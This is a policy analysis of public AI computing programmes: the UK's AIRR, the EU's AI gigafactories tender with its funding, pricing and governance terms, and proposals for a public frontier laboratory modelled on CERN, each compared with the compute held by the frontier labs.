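AIRR can't produce a public model near the frontier. The Llama-sized run would take all of Isambard-AI almost six months, during which nobody else could use the machine, and the published open routes offer at most 150,000 GPU-hours. A minister could probably order an exception, but the resulting model would be on the scale of one that Meta released in 2024.

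This matters for the most popular argument for the program, that it reduces dependence on foreign companies. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes how British firms lost access overnight to a frontier model they had started building on, because of a decision in another country. The danger is real, but AIRR is only a partial remedy. If the allocation rules let them, those firms could run an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, but it would be weaker than the one they lost. The machines also depend on American chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD. That is one reason for the government to buy from British designers, although £150 million of novel chips won't end the dependence.

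Critics of the program want different things from it. Parsons complains about its speed. The industry body techUK (2025) welcomed the roadmap but worried that many older public machines were about to reach the end of their lives. More money and steadier planning would satisfy both. Shearer and Davies, writing in the journal *Renewal*, start from the vast amounts of data and computing power that modern AI consumes. A larger AIRR would not be enough for anyone who worries about who can afford those resources, because a few companies would still control the most capable models.

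A more specific objection to the grants to start-ups is that they use public machines to build private products. A company that trains a model on Isambard-AI may keep it to itself. The state could at least take a share of the profits in return, but when the Sovereign AI Unit announced its first seven companies, it was investing only in Callosum and giving the other six computing time.

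## Buying time on private machines through the EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union helps pay for public supercomputers, and it now plans to support much larger machines that it won't own. Private consortia will finance, build and run these "AI gigafactories." The EU and its member states will be anchor customers, signing long contracts for a share of the computing time that help operators raise the money for a facility. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, asked for bids in July 2026. It expects to choose up to seven projects in early 2027.

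### From supercomputers to gigafactories

*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) puts the number of EuroHPC supercomputers at 12, although one of them, Alice Recoque in France, won't arrive until 2027. Germany's JUPITER is among the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI and 1.4 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If nobody else used it, it could do the idealized Llama-sized run of 23 million GPU-hours in about 40 days.

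Nineteen "AI factories" help AI developers use public machines like these, with free support for start-ups and smaller companies. Thirteen smaller "antennas" extend the network. The first seven AI factories, in cities from Barcelona to Athens, cost €1.5 billion, and the EU paid half, according to EUbusiness. EuroHPC JU expects a single gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion.

The larger machines are partly meant for frontier models. According to a text from the Council of the EU (2025), the next generation of these models will bring a leap in capabilities, and regions able to develop them will lead in innovation and attract the best talent. EuroHPC JU's existing rules didn't cover projects of this kind, so the EU changed them in January 2026.

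The new rules allowed the EU and the states either to pay part of the equipment cost up front or to promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time, according to the digital policy group Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). In guidance issued before the call, EuroHPC JU told consortia that they could choose between the two, but the final tender offers only the purchase of time.

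Buying computing time protects taxpayers from some risks. Payments start only when a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, so a consortium that runs late or over budget bears the cost itself. But the public has no machine when the contract ends, whereas JUPITER's public owners can decide what to do with it as it ages.

### What the tender offers

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the projects into four medium sites and three large ones. Each site would grow in two phases.

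| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1, each | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2, each | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for phase 1, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for phase 2, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Bids due | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

The EU pays the amount in the table or 17 percent of the site's spending on computing equipment, whichever is lower. Member states must at least match the EU's money, so public money can equal about a third of the equipment cost. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building, electricity and staff.

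The 17 percent cap may matter more than the headline amounts. A large site has to spend €1.18 billion on equipment in phase 1 to get the full €200 million. At the $35,000 a chip that SpaceXAI paid for Colossus, the minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost just enough, about €1.2 billion (at $1.15 to the euro). But the consortia will buy their chips in 2027 or 2028. If chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same capacity would cost about €550 million after three years, and the EU's share would fall to €94 million. A consortium that wanted the full amount would then have to build about twice the minimum. EuroHPC JU encourages this by giving bidders extra points for size, up to 70,000 H100-equivalents in a large site's first phase.

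The cap would also limit how much a site could draw later. To draw the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment, more than EuroHPC JU's low-end estimate for an entire gigafactory.

### Firm money and hoped-for money

The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when the call opened (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

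| Source | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | Up to €1 billion | Available in the current EU budget |
| Member states, phase 1 | At least as much as the EU pays | Needs a firm national commitment for each site |
| EU, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget |
| Member states, phase 2 | At least as much as the EU pays | Indicative |
| Private investors | More than €20 billion | Hoped for |

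An auditor should count the €4 billion for phase 2 as zero for now, because the money is not yet secured. EU governments and the European Parliament have to agree on the next seven-year budget. The EU also has to set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, adopt a new spending program and then find the money in each annual budget. EuroHPC JU describes its figures for 2028 and later as illustrative.

Even the €2 billion for phase 1 is a maximum, because the 17 percent cap may lower it. Over five years, it comes to €400 million a year, or about $460 million, for all seven sites combined. That is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

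### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC JU originally set one deadline, November 12, for all bids. In October, having received no bids, it extended the deadline by three weeks to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The early lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On November 5, EuroHPC JU gave medium sites until February so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It kept the December 3 deadline for large sites. EuroHPC JU treats bids as confidential, and there was no public list of bidders two days after that deadline.

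Winning consortia must open their sites within 18 months of signing. If EuroHPC JU signs the first contracts in spring 2027, those sites would have to be running by autumn 2028, and public payments would continue until 2033. Once phase 2 money became available, a consortium would have up to 12 months to expand. Full-sized sites are therefore unlikely before 2029.

Some candidates are already known. Stan (2026) reported in November, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, that Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage company Skeleton have teamed up for a Nordic-Baltic bid. They would spread the machines across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

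Portugal is planning a bid to host an AI gigafactory in Sines, a port with undersea cables and plenty of power. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the country would spend up to €200 million on computing time, which would match the EU's share of a large site's first phase.

The German bids look less settled. In July, *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl supermarkets, among the contenders. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has since set conditions for taking part. Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos have left a consortium involving the construction company Hochtief, according to *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026), which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt.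 The news came out on December 4, the day after bids for large sites were due.

EuroHPC JU won't select a project, however high its score, unless the host country has firmly committed its share of the funding for phase 1. If Germany funds only one site, the second-best German consortium loses even if it outscores every bid from other countries. Eighteen member states had signed the purchasing agreement by the launch, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Romania wasn't among them. Its candidate, the Black Sea AI Gigafactory, which Lockwood describes as lacking a clear industry leader, can't be selected unless the Romanian government commits money.

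### How large the sites would be

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2, compared with the 1,743,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Machine or site | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 2.3% |
| One large site, phase 2 | 100,000 | 5.7% |
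| All seven sites, phase 1 | 220,000 | 13% |
| All seven sites, phase 2 | 600,000 | 34% |

Together, the seven gigafactories would have about as much computing capacity as SpaceXAI had in total in 2025. But no single project could train a model on all seven, because they would be in at least seven countries and under separate operators. The largest required site would have 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a seventh of what Meta's Prometheus had in May 2026.

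The percentages are also somewhat generous because EuroHPC JU doesn't define an H100-equivalent as Epoch AI does. Instead of looking only at 8-bit speed, it gives each chip a score at several precisions, using

score at one precision = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ speed that memory allows + 1 ÷ arithmetic speed).

A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory scores less than its advertised speed suggests. EuroHPC JU takes a weighted sum, in which 8-bit arithmetic counts for 37.5 percent, 16-bit for 35 percent, 4-bit for 22.5 percent and 32-bit for 5 percent. It then divides the result by the H100's result.

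The two methods give quite different results for newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 equals 2.53 H100s by Epoch's measure and 3.44 by EuroHPC JU's. Almost all of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB200 does very fast and for which the H100 scores zero. Without it, the GB200 would score about 2.4 by EuroHPC JU's method. This arithmetic is most useful for running finished models, so including it makes some sense for a facility that will do a lot of inference, but it overstates the sites' capacity for ordinary training.

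If all seven sites used GB200s, their 600,000 H100-equivalents would be about 441,000 by Epoch's measure, or 25 percent of OpenAI's capacity instead of 34 percent. The number of physical chips would be much smaller than either figure. EuroHPC JU rates Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system at 7.26 H100s per chip, so a large site could meet the phase 1 minimum with about 5,500 Vera Rubin chips, roughly the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

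OpenAI is also much bigger now, with about 7 million H100-equivalents if the forecasts were right. If it only doubled its capacity in each of the next two years, much slower than its recent growth, it would have 28 million by the end of 2028. The seven phase 1 sites would have less than 1 percent of that capacity, and the completed sites about 2 percent.

### How much time the public money buys

Only the time that the EU and the states buy would be public compute, and it would be a minority of this capacity. If a large phase 1 site gets €400 million of public money over five years and the price is €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the money would pay for about 4,600 chips running around the clock (€400 million ÷ (€2 × 8,760 hours × 5 years)). That is 11 percent of the site's 40,000 chips.

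The real price depends partly on the kind of service. EuroHPC JU distinguishes three layers:

1. Layer 1 gives expert teams managed access to the chips themselves.
2. Layer 2 adds a ready-made platform for building, training and adjusting models.
3. Layer 3 provides finished models and AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies that don't have AI specialists.

At large sites, the first contract assigns 60 percent of the public time to Layers 1 and 2 together and 40 percent to Layer 3. Medium sites split that time evenly. EuroHPC JU may shift the mix by up to 10 percent in the first contract and can change it in later ones. A public buyer that needs only bare chips still has to pay the Layer 2 price.

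No consortium has published its prices. EuroHPC JU illustrates its bid scoring with sample prices of €2.00 to €2.50 an hour for Layer 2 and €2.80 to €3.50 for Layer 3. For a large site, Layer 2 counts for 60% of the average price and Layer 3 for 40%, so the average is €2.32 at the low end and €2.90 at the high end. The May 2026 bulk price of about $1.95 comes to about €1.25 in EuroHPC JU's more generous unit, if the chips are GB200s. That price is for bare chips, so it is probably too low for a managed service.

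| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Basis | Chips kept busy for five years | Share of a large site's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.25 | Bulk price of bare chips, May 2026 | 7,300 | 18% |
| €2.00 | Round figure | 4,600 | 11% |
| €2.32 | Lower sample prices, 60/40 mix | 3,900 | 10% |
| €2.90 | Higher sample prices, 60/40 mix | 3,100 | 8% |

The public share of a site's capacity is very unlikely to be more than a third, and roughly a tenth is a reasonable guess. Public money can't exceed about a third of the equipment cost, and the price of computing time also has to cover electricity, staff and the building. The share is easy to overestimate because bidders will quote prices per physical chip, while EuroHPC JU counts each Nvidia GB300 as 4.55 H100s. If a site offered GB300s at €2 an hour, the public money would seem to buy more than half of the site, but an operator that sold half its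 capacity for so little would lose money.

Across all seven sites, the full €2 billion would keep between 16,000 and 37,000 H100-equivalents in use, depending on the price. The guaranteed public part of the gigafactories' first phase is therefore roughly equivalent to one more JUPITER. At the lower sample prices, that is about 850 million hours over five years, while OpenAI's final training runs probably used very roughly 790 million in 2025 alone.

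Prices could move in either direction before phase 2. EuroHPC JU states that the cost of a unit of performance will stay at or below the original level, but its formula for updating prices doesn't guarantee this:

new price = 0.8 × old price × change in inflation index × change in rental price index + 0.2 × old price.

If rental prices rose 30 percent, as they did in the months before May 2026, and the inflation index stayed flat, the public price would rise 24 percent. If rental prices halved, the public price would fall 40 percent. Before signing, a careful buyer would ask for the promised ceiling to be written into the contract.

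### Getting one large block

For exceptionally heavy work such as training a large model, the consortium must try to give the public buyers a single block of chips, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible."

This clause greatly affects how long a run takes. At the lower sample prices, the public buyers at a large site would have about 103 million chip-hours of Layer 1 and 2 time over five years, and the Llama-sized run would use a little over a fifth of them. Spread evenly over the five years, those hours amount to about 2,400 chips running continuously, on which the run would take 13 months. If the operator cleared all 40,000 of the site's chips for the run, it would take 24 days, using the same number of chip-hours and presumably at the same price.

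The operator would have a strong reason to refuse, because it would have to push out every commercial customer for more than three weeks, and large customers will probably have contracts that forbid it. If a cloud company had rented 60 percent of the site, the public buyers could get at most 16,000 chips, and the run would take two months. Bidders get no points for guaranteeing a block under the criteria for choosing the winners.

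EuroHPC JU and the member states buy separate shares of the hours, and each state decides how to use its own. A run that needed all the hours would therefore require EuroHPC JU, at least one government and the operator to agree.

Projects that cover several countries make the problem worse because they split the public buyers' time between sites. In EuroHPC JU's example, a project with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another would get four-fifths of the EU's money at the first site and one-fifth at the second. The Nordic-Baltic bid could face a similar split, but it might also serve researchers in four countries better, and EuroHPC JU can give cross-border projects extra credit for that.

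A stronger contract would state the block's minimum size, how many days a year the public can claim it, and how much notice the operator gets. Consortia would charge more for these guarantees, but nobody could responsibly plan a frontier training run on a gigafactory without them.

### Who controls a gigafactory

Every consortium needs a coordinator that citizens or entities of EU member states effectively control. To assess control, EuroHPC JU considers voting rights, board seats and financial or commercial ties as well as majority ownership. The coordinator must lead the project, so a consortium can't satisfy the rule with a European shell company. A second body, the hosting entity, must be based in the EU, and qualified staff from either the coordinator or the hosting entity must run the critical systems from EU territory.

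Other members can come from much further away. Eligible countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

A Public Governance Body oversees each site. Major changes to the site's ownership, finances or purpose need its approval, as does any deal with a non-EU customer that might threaten European security or interests. It also monitors who uses the machines. But it doesn't choose research projects or decide what anyone trains, so it can't order a consortium to train a public model. Proposals for a European public laboratory would create a body with that power.

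The rules are looser for the largest customers. Hyperscalers can be anchor customers too, and can run their part of a site as they like. Their services may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions, including the requirement to keep data in the EU. The consortium must still screen the final users of the whole site, including any capacity that a hyperscaler rents. If that screening works, the governance body would know who was using the chips, but it might not object to a hyperscaler using them to serve a frontier lab.

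Some of the public's computing time could also go to running products from large AI companies, because Layer 3 includes ready-made models, which may be commercial. A ministry that used its share of a gigafactory to run a frontier lab's model would get a useful service but still depend on the lab.

The chips will be American, at least at first. All the chips on EuroHPC JU's list of examples come from Nvidia, AMD or Google. EuroHPC JU encourages consortia to consider European chips by phase 2 but doesn't require them. It is firmer about software, and expects each site to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening. European software would make it easier to change suppliers later, but it wouldn't help if the United States restricted chip exports before a site had its machines.

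The public buyers also depend on each consortium's competence, and the entry requirements are modest. A bidder needs average yearly revenue above €200 million and must have built and operated a data center of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years, while a full-sized large site needs 150 megawatts. Experience at a similar scale adds at most 12 of the 100 technical points to a bidder's score.

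### Demand and the other objections

The gigafactories' business model depends on customers for roughly nine-tenths of the first-phase capacity. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Höttges objects that the tender terms promise too little use of the machines. EuroHPC JU answers that a long public contract gives operators financial security. It does for the part the public buys, but a guaranteed tenth of the revenue won't persuade many banks to finance the rest of the capacity.

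Telekom's Munich data center offers some evidence of demand. Telekom opened it in February without government money, and the first stage is already full, with customers including Siemens and Daimler Trucks, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. The company is now spending nearly €250 million more to double the number of chips and bring the site to 20 megawatts, which would be 11,000 to 19,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate.

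European companies want this kind of computing power, but one full data center isn't enough evidence of demand for all seven gigafactories the EU wants. A large gigafactory at full size would be five to nine times as big as the expanded Munich site.

Open Future expects hyperscalers to fill much of the gap. It argues that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It notes that European data center operators already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts recover the investment sooner.

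EuroHPC JU accepts that the gigafactories will need large customers at the start, and it expects each consortium to present a "time-bound strategy" for bringing in more European users. It sets a deadline for European software, but none for European users to have a given share of the machines. A consortium could therefore win with a plausible plan, lease most of its site to one American company and find it very hard to change that later. A better contract would require the share of European users to rise by a fixed amount each year and reduce the public payments if it didn't.

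In a March letter, EAIF (2026), a European AI group, asked for the gigafactories to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions. Others would be admitted only with prior approval and where this clearly served European interests. EuroHPC JU adopted the approval rule only for deals that raise concerns, and left the sites open to customers worldwide. Full reservation would make the sites more European, but the consortia would find it even harder to fill them.

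The same letter warned that some countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets and couldn't promise large sums in time. The tender partly addresses this by letting several countries share the matching payment and by leaving their phase 2 contributions open. EuroHPC JU still had to extend the deadline for medium sites for the reason the letter gave.

Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told a Portuguese newspaper that bureaucracy was the main concern of German investors watching the Sines bid. An application can run to 300 pages, and companies must also report large financial contributions from foreign governments. EuroHPC JU's defense is that a single competition covers both phases, so winners won't have to compete again for the expansion.

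The European Commission's broader case is about scale. Verdict quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as calling access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe." Her argument is strongest for European companies that can afford to rent thousands of chips and would rather not use an American cloud. It is weaker for public bodies, because a large site does little to help a buyer with a tenth of the hours and no guaranteed block.

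Open Future also questions whether Europe needs such large sites. It argues that by building them before the demand exists, the EU steers European AI toward methods that need that much computing power. The Council would presumably reply that the most capable models do need it, and the labs' spending supports that view. But for research access, the small clusters and practical help that Davies and Vipra's interviewees wanted may be a better use of the money, and the AI factories already offer some of that help.

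## Designing a public frontier laboratory, the "CERN for AI"

Unlike the public buyers at a gigafactory, a public laboratory could order the training of a public model, because it would employ the researchers and choose its own projects. Most proposals for one borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they copy different parts of it, and some copy almost nothing. As of December 2026, no government has built such a laboratory. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European countries launched on December 2.

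### What made CERN work

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Many of Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could match the American or Soviet research effort alone, so the founders pooled their money and built one laboratory. Each member's share of the budget depends on the size of its economy. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

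Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), a confederation of European AI laboratories, put CERN's success down to six features:

1. A treaty between governments gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the European Commission controls it.
3. Each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body.
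4. Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
5. It brings people, money and machines together in one place.
6. Researchers from all over Europe work there for a while and take what they learn home.

A country that wants to stop paying for CERN has to withdraw from a treaty, which is slower and more embarrassing than cutting a budget line. The Superconducting Super Collider, a larger accelerator in Texas, needed new money from the US Congress every year, as NAIRR does. Congress canceled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it.

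### Different projects under one name

Hoos and Irgens want a close copy of CERN. A group of EU countries and like-minded neighbors would set up a research center by treaty and pay for it entirely with public money. Hoos and Irgens don't estimate the cost.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a European developer of advanced models. Its design for one is far more detailed than anyone else's and differs from CERN in most respects.

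Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has published research on an international body that would focus on AI safety and might not build frontier models. Such a body could be much cheaper, since much safety research needs only open-weight models. It could also invite rival countries, as CERN did during the Cold War. But it would have no model of its own to offer if private labs stopped selling access to theirs.

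The European Commission uses the name most loosely. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI." According to Hoos and Irgens, the Commission has since likened both the gigafactories and its program for AI in science to a CERN for AI.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) say the institution must eventually be able to work on the world's most capable systems, even if it doesn't at first. It must also improve Europe's economy and security from the start. They reject the EU's AI factories as a basis for the institution because each factory can spend at most €400 million on computing equipment and none has its own research strategy.

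CFG puts the laboratory's cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that to compete with the leading companies by 2026, the laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses, with very fast connections between them.

The internal structure comes from ARPA, the American defense research agency now called DARPA. ARPA gives program directors a budget and wide freedom to hire outside teams, and keeps few permanent researchers. CFG would add in-house teams, because sensitive work needs tighter security and people building a large model have to exchange ideas quickly.

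The programs fall into four areas: basic research on how models work and how to make them reliable, scaling up promising methods, applications for neglected social problems, and hardware. At least a quarter of the computing power and staff spending would go to basic research, so that quick commercial wins don't crowd it out. CFG would accept about nine in ten programs failing if the successes were important enough. That rule is reasonable for speculative research, but the laboratory couldn't apply it to frontier training runs because it could afford only a few.

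CFG recommends establishing the laboratory as a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's main treaty, the same legal form as EuroHPC JU. National parliaments wouldn't have to ratify a new treaty, so the laboratory could start sooner than CERN did. But like EuroHPC JU, it would depend partly on the EU's seven-year budgets, so it would lack the stable funding that Hoos and Irgens consider essential.

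Member countries would keep control through a Member Representative Board. The first members would be the EU countries, the other European Economic Area countries (such as Norway), and trusted research partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. Two independent expert boards, one for "Mission Alignment" and one for "Scaling & Deployment", would check the work against the institution's goals and take public feedback. They would guide the laboratory but couldn't overrule its members.

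CFG wouldn't publish everything, and Reddel and Pataki propose tiers of security and access. The top tier would protect the most sensitive research. Petropoulos and colleagues want strong protection for the laboratory's model weights. In the open tier, companies would help turn basic research into products for robotics, science and public services. Participating companies and countries would get data sets and research results.

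Companies would contribute to the core budget, pay for particular programs, license the laboratory's technology and rent its spare computing power. Reddel and Pataki also suggest a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. These arrangements are hard to reconcile with their argument that the laboratory would be safer than a company because it would work for society rather than shareholders. An institution that depends on licensing income has a reason to keep its best model closed and to release it before competitors release theirs.

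### What €35 billion would buy now

CFG's machine would have been a serious competitor if it had existed a year ago. Nvidia's GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, each equal to 2.53 H100s, so 200,000 superchips come to about 1.01 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, that would have placed the laboratory fourth in the world by computing power, just ahead of Meta's AI lab. (If CFG meant 200,000 single GPUs, the figure is half as large. But it estimates that €400 million would buy and connect some 5,000 GB200s, or €80,000 each, which fits a superchip better than a single GPU.)

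At €80,000 each, the superchips would cost €16 billion, roughly half of the budget. The rest would have to cover buildings, electricity, outside research and staff.

The labs' spending has since outgrown CFG's plan, which budgeted €30–35 billion ($34–40 billion at $1.15 to the euro) over three years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, and Anthropic now spends at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about the same as CFG's three-year budget.

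Cheaper chips make up for some of this. Optimistically, Europe could approve the plan soon and have the machines running at the end of 2028.

1. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, €16 billion would buy 1.3³, or 2.2 times, as much computing power as in 2025. That is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.
2. OpenAI would have 28 million by then if it doubled its roughly 7 million each year, and the public laboratory would have 8 percent of that.
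3. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. A laboratory without customers could use nearly all of its own, so the fairer comparison is with 14 million, and the share rises to 16 percent.

| Spending on machines | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total | Share of OpenAI's research half |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16 billion at 2025 prices, against OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1,010,000 | 58% | 116% |
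| The same machines, against OpenAI at the end of 2026 | 1,010,000 | 14% | 29% |
| €16 billion at 2028 prices, against OpenAI at the end of 2028 | 2,200,000 | 8% | 16% |

OpenAI's research half probably passed 2.2 million H100-equivalents around September 2026, so at the end of 2028 the laboratory would have the research capacity that OpenAI had a little over two years earlier. If chips got no cheaper after 2025, the laboratory would be almost three years behind. This is plausible, since GPU-hour prices rose between late 2025 and May 2026.

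Two years is too long for goal (c), a public model only months behind the best private one. The laboratory would need about €100 billion of machines to match the research half of OpenAI's compute in 2028, or about €70 billion to stay six months behind, and it would have to keep buying machines after that.

CFG's budget would still buy far more computing power than any public program has today. Using the whole machine, the laboratory could repeat all the computation in OpenAI's final training runs of 2025 in about 15 days. Europe could have a strong general model that no foreign company could withdraw. The model would probably be a few generations behind those of the frontier labs, though perhaps not as far behind as the chip count suggests, because later developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power.

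### What Europe has funded

RAISE is the Commission's "Resource for AI Science in Europe". *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) describes the pilot as a virtual institute to coordinate resources for scientists. The €107 million pilot costs about a three-hundredth of what CFG asked for. Gülen also mentions €600 million for access to gigafactories and €75 million to train researchers. Together, these sums far exceed the pilot's budget, so they must come from elsewhere in the EU's research program. The €600 million can't buy computing time at a gigafactory until one opens, most likely in late 2028.

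RAISE has little in common with CERN. It has no treaty and no site, and it focuses on using AI in other sciences. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) gives examples such as reviewing scientific literature and automating laboratory experiments. Those are worthwhile aims, but researchers can pursue them with models from American companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science* argued that the slow adoption of AI in European science reflects a deeper problem, Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own.

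In October 2026 the Commission added a donation scheme to RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral among the first to pledge support. Donors can offer models, computing power, software or training, and must show a commitment to science beyond their direct commercial interests. This makes RAISE look a lot like the American NAIRR, and it means RAISE can't be a counterweight to the frontier labs that supply its models.

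**The Frontier AI Initiative** is the Commission's effort to have European companies and researchers build advanced models. Its most concrete step is a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. The article's headline values the project in the millions and its summary in the billions, so the size of the award needs to be checked against the award itself. The model may well be useful to speakers of Maltese or Latvian, whom commercial labs have less reason to serve. But the competition ends when the winner delivers its model, and staying near the frontier would require a new one every few months.

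EFAI comes closest to a real laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission. The Élysée's launch announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a nonprofit research laboratory that will practice open science and look "beyond large language models." Its projects are supposed to be too long-term for venture capital and too big for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

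EFAI's founders say it will start with more than €1 billion. The firmest part is €800 million over five years from private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits. The countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines, but Paperjam's *IA* reports that each country's exact contribution has not been settled.

EFAI would get a hundred million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they are H100s or similar, its capacity would be 0.7 percent of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 and nearly half that of the German supercomputer JUPITER. EFAI could do four idealized Llama-sized training runs a year. OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 took roughly eight times as many GPU-hours as EFAI would have in a year for all its work.

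At $1.95 an hour, the computing time is worth about €170 million a year, and the private money adds €160 million. The total, about €330 million, is roughly 3 percent of the yearly budget in CFG's plan and equals what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every three days in 2026.

| | CERN | CFG's design | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Particle physics | General-purpose AI models | AI tools for scientists | New kinds of AI |
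| Legal basis | Treaty | Joint undertaking under EU law | Pilot in the EU's research program | European consortium, awaiting approval |
| Money | Member countries | EU, member countries and companies | €107 million, plus donations | €800 million from companies, plus planned public computing time |
| Place | One site | At most five campuses | Virtual | A laboratory that uses several countries' machines |
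| Results | Public | Partly restricted | Public, as is normal for EU research | Open science |

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which the Commission can create at the request of at least three member states, without all 27 having to agree. Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's independence to its public funding, but most of EFAI's committed funding is private. AMD sells AI chips, and Schwarz Digits has been a contender to run a gigafactory. Both could gain from the laboratory's later purchases, so EFAI's rules should keep them out of those decisions.

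EFAI's small size matters less if its researchers find something better than today's language models. Its founders seem to be betting on that, and I think it is the only bet they can make with this budget. If the researchers don't find it, EFAI will still be a worthwhile, well-equipped research institute, but not a public model developer near the frontier.

### Choices a designer has to make

**One site or several.** Training works best when all the chips are close together. If CFG's original machine stood on one campus, it would be larger than Meta's Prometheus site was in May 2026. Split equally among five campuses, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents on each. Fast links let one training run use several campuses, but they add cost and engineering work. But the whole machine would draw about a gigawatt at Epoch AI's conversion rate, and few places in Europe can supply that quickly.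 Five campuses of about 200 megawatts would be easier to power and more acceptable to governments that each want one. The researchers don't need to be as spread out as the chips, so a sensible compromise would be a single main laboratory for them, one campus much larger than the others for training, and the remaining campuses for experiments.

**Open or restricted results.** CERN can publish everything because its measurements, such as those of the Higgs boson, can do little harm. An open-weight model can help someone write malware, and its developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them. Yet secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of a public laboratory, since voters and independent scientists couldn't check what it had built.

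Whether the laboratory publishes its model weights should depend largely on how far it trails the frontier. If it is two years behind, open-weight models of similar ability will probably exist already, and publishing another adds little danger. If it catches up, it will face the same dilemma as Anthropic and OpenAI, and may also withhold a model. The founders could write the rule down in advance. For example, the laboratory might publish the weights of any model once an equally capable one is freely available, and give independent testers access to its other models from the first day of internal use.

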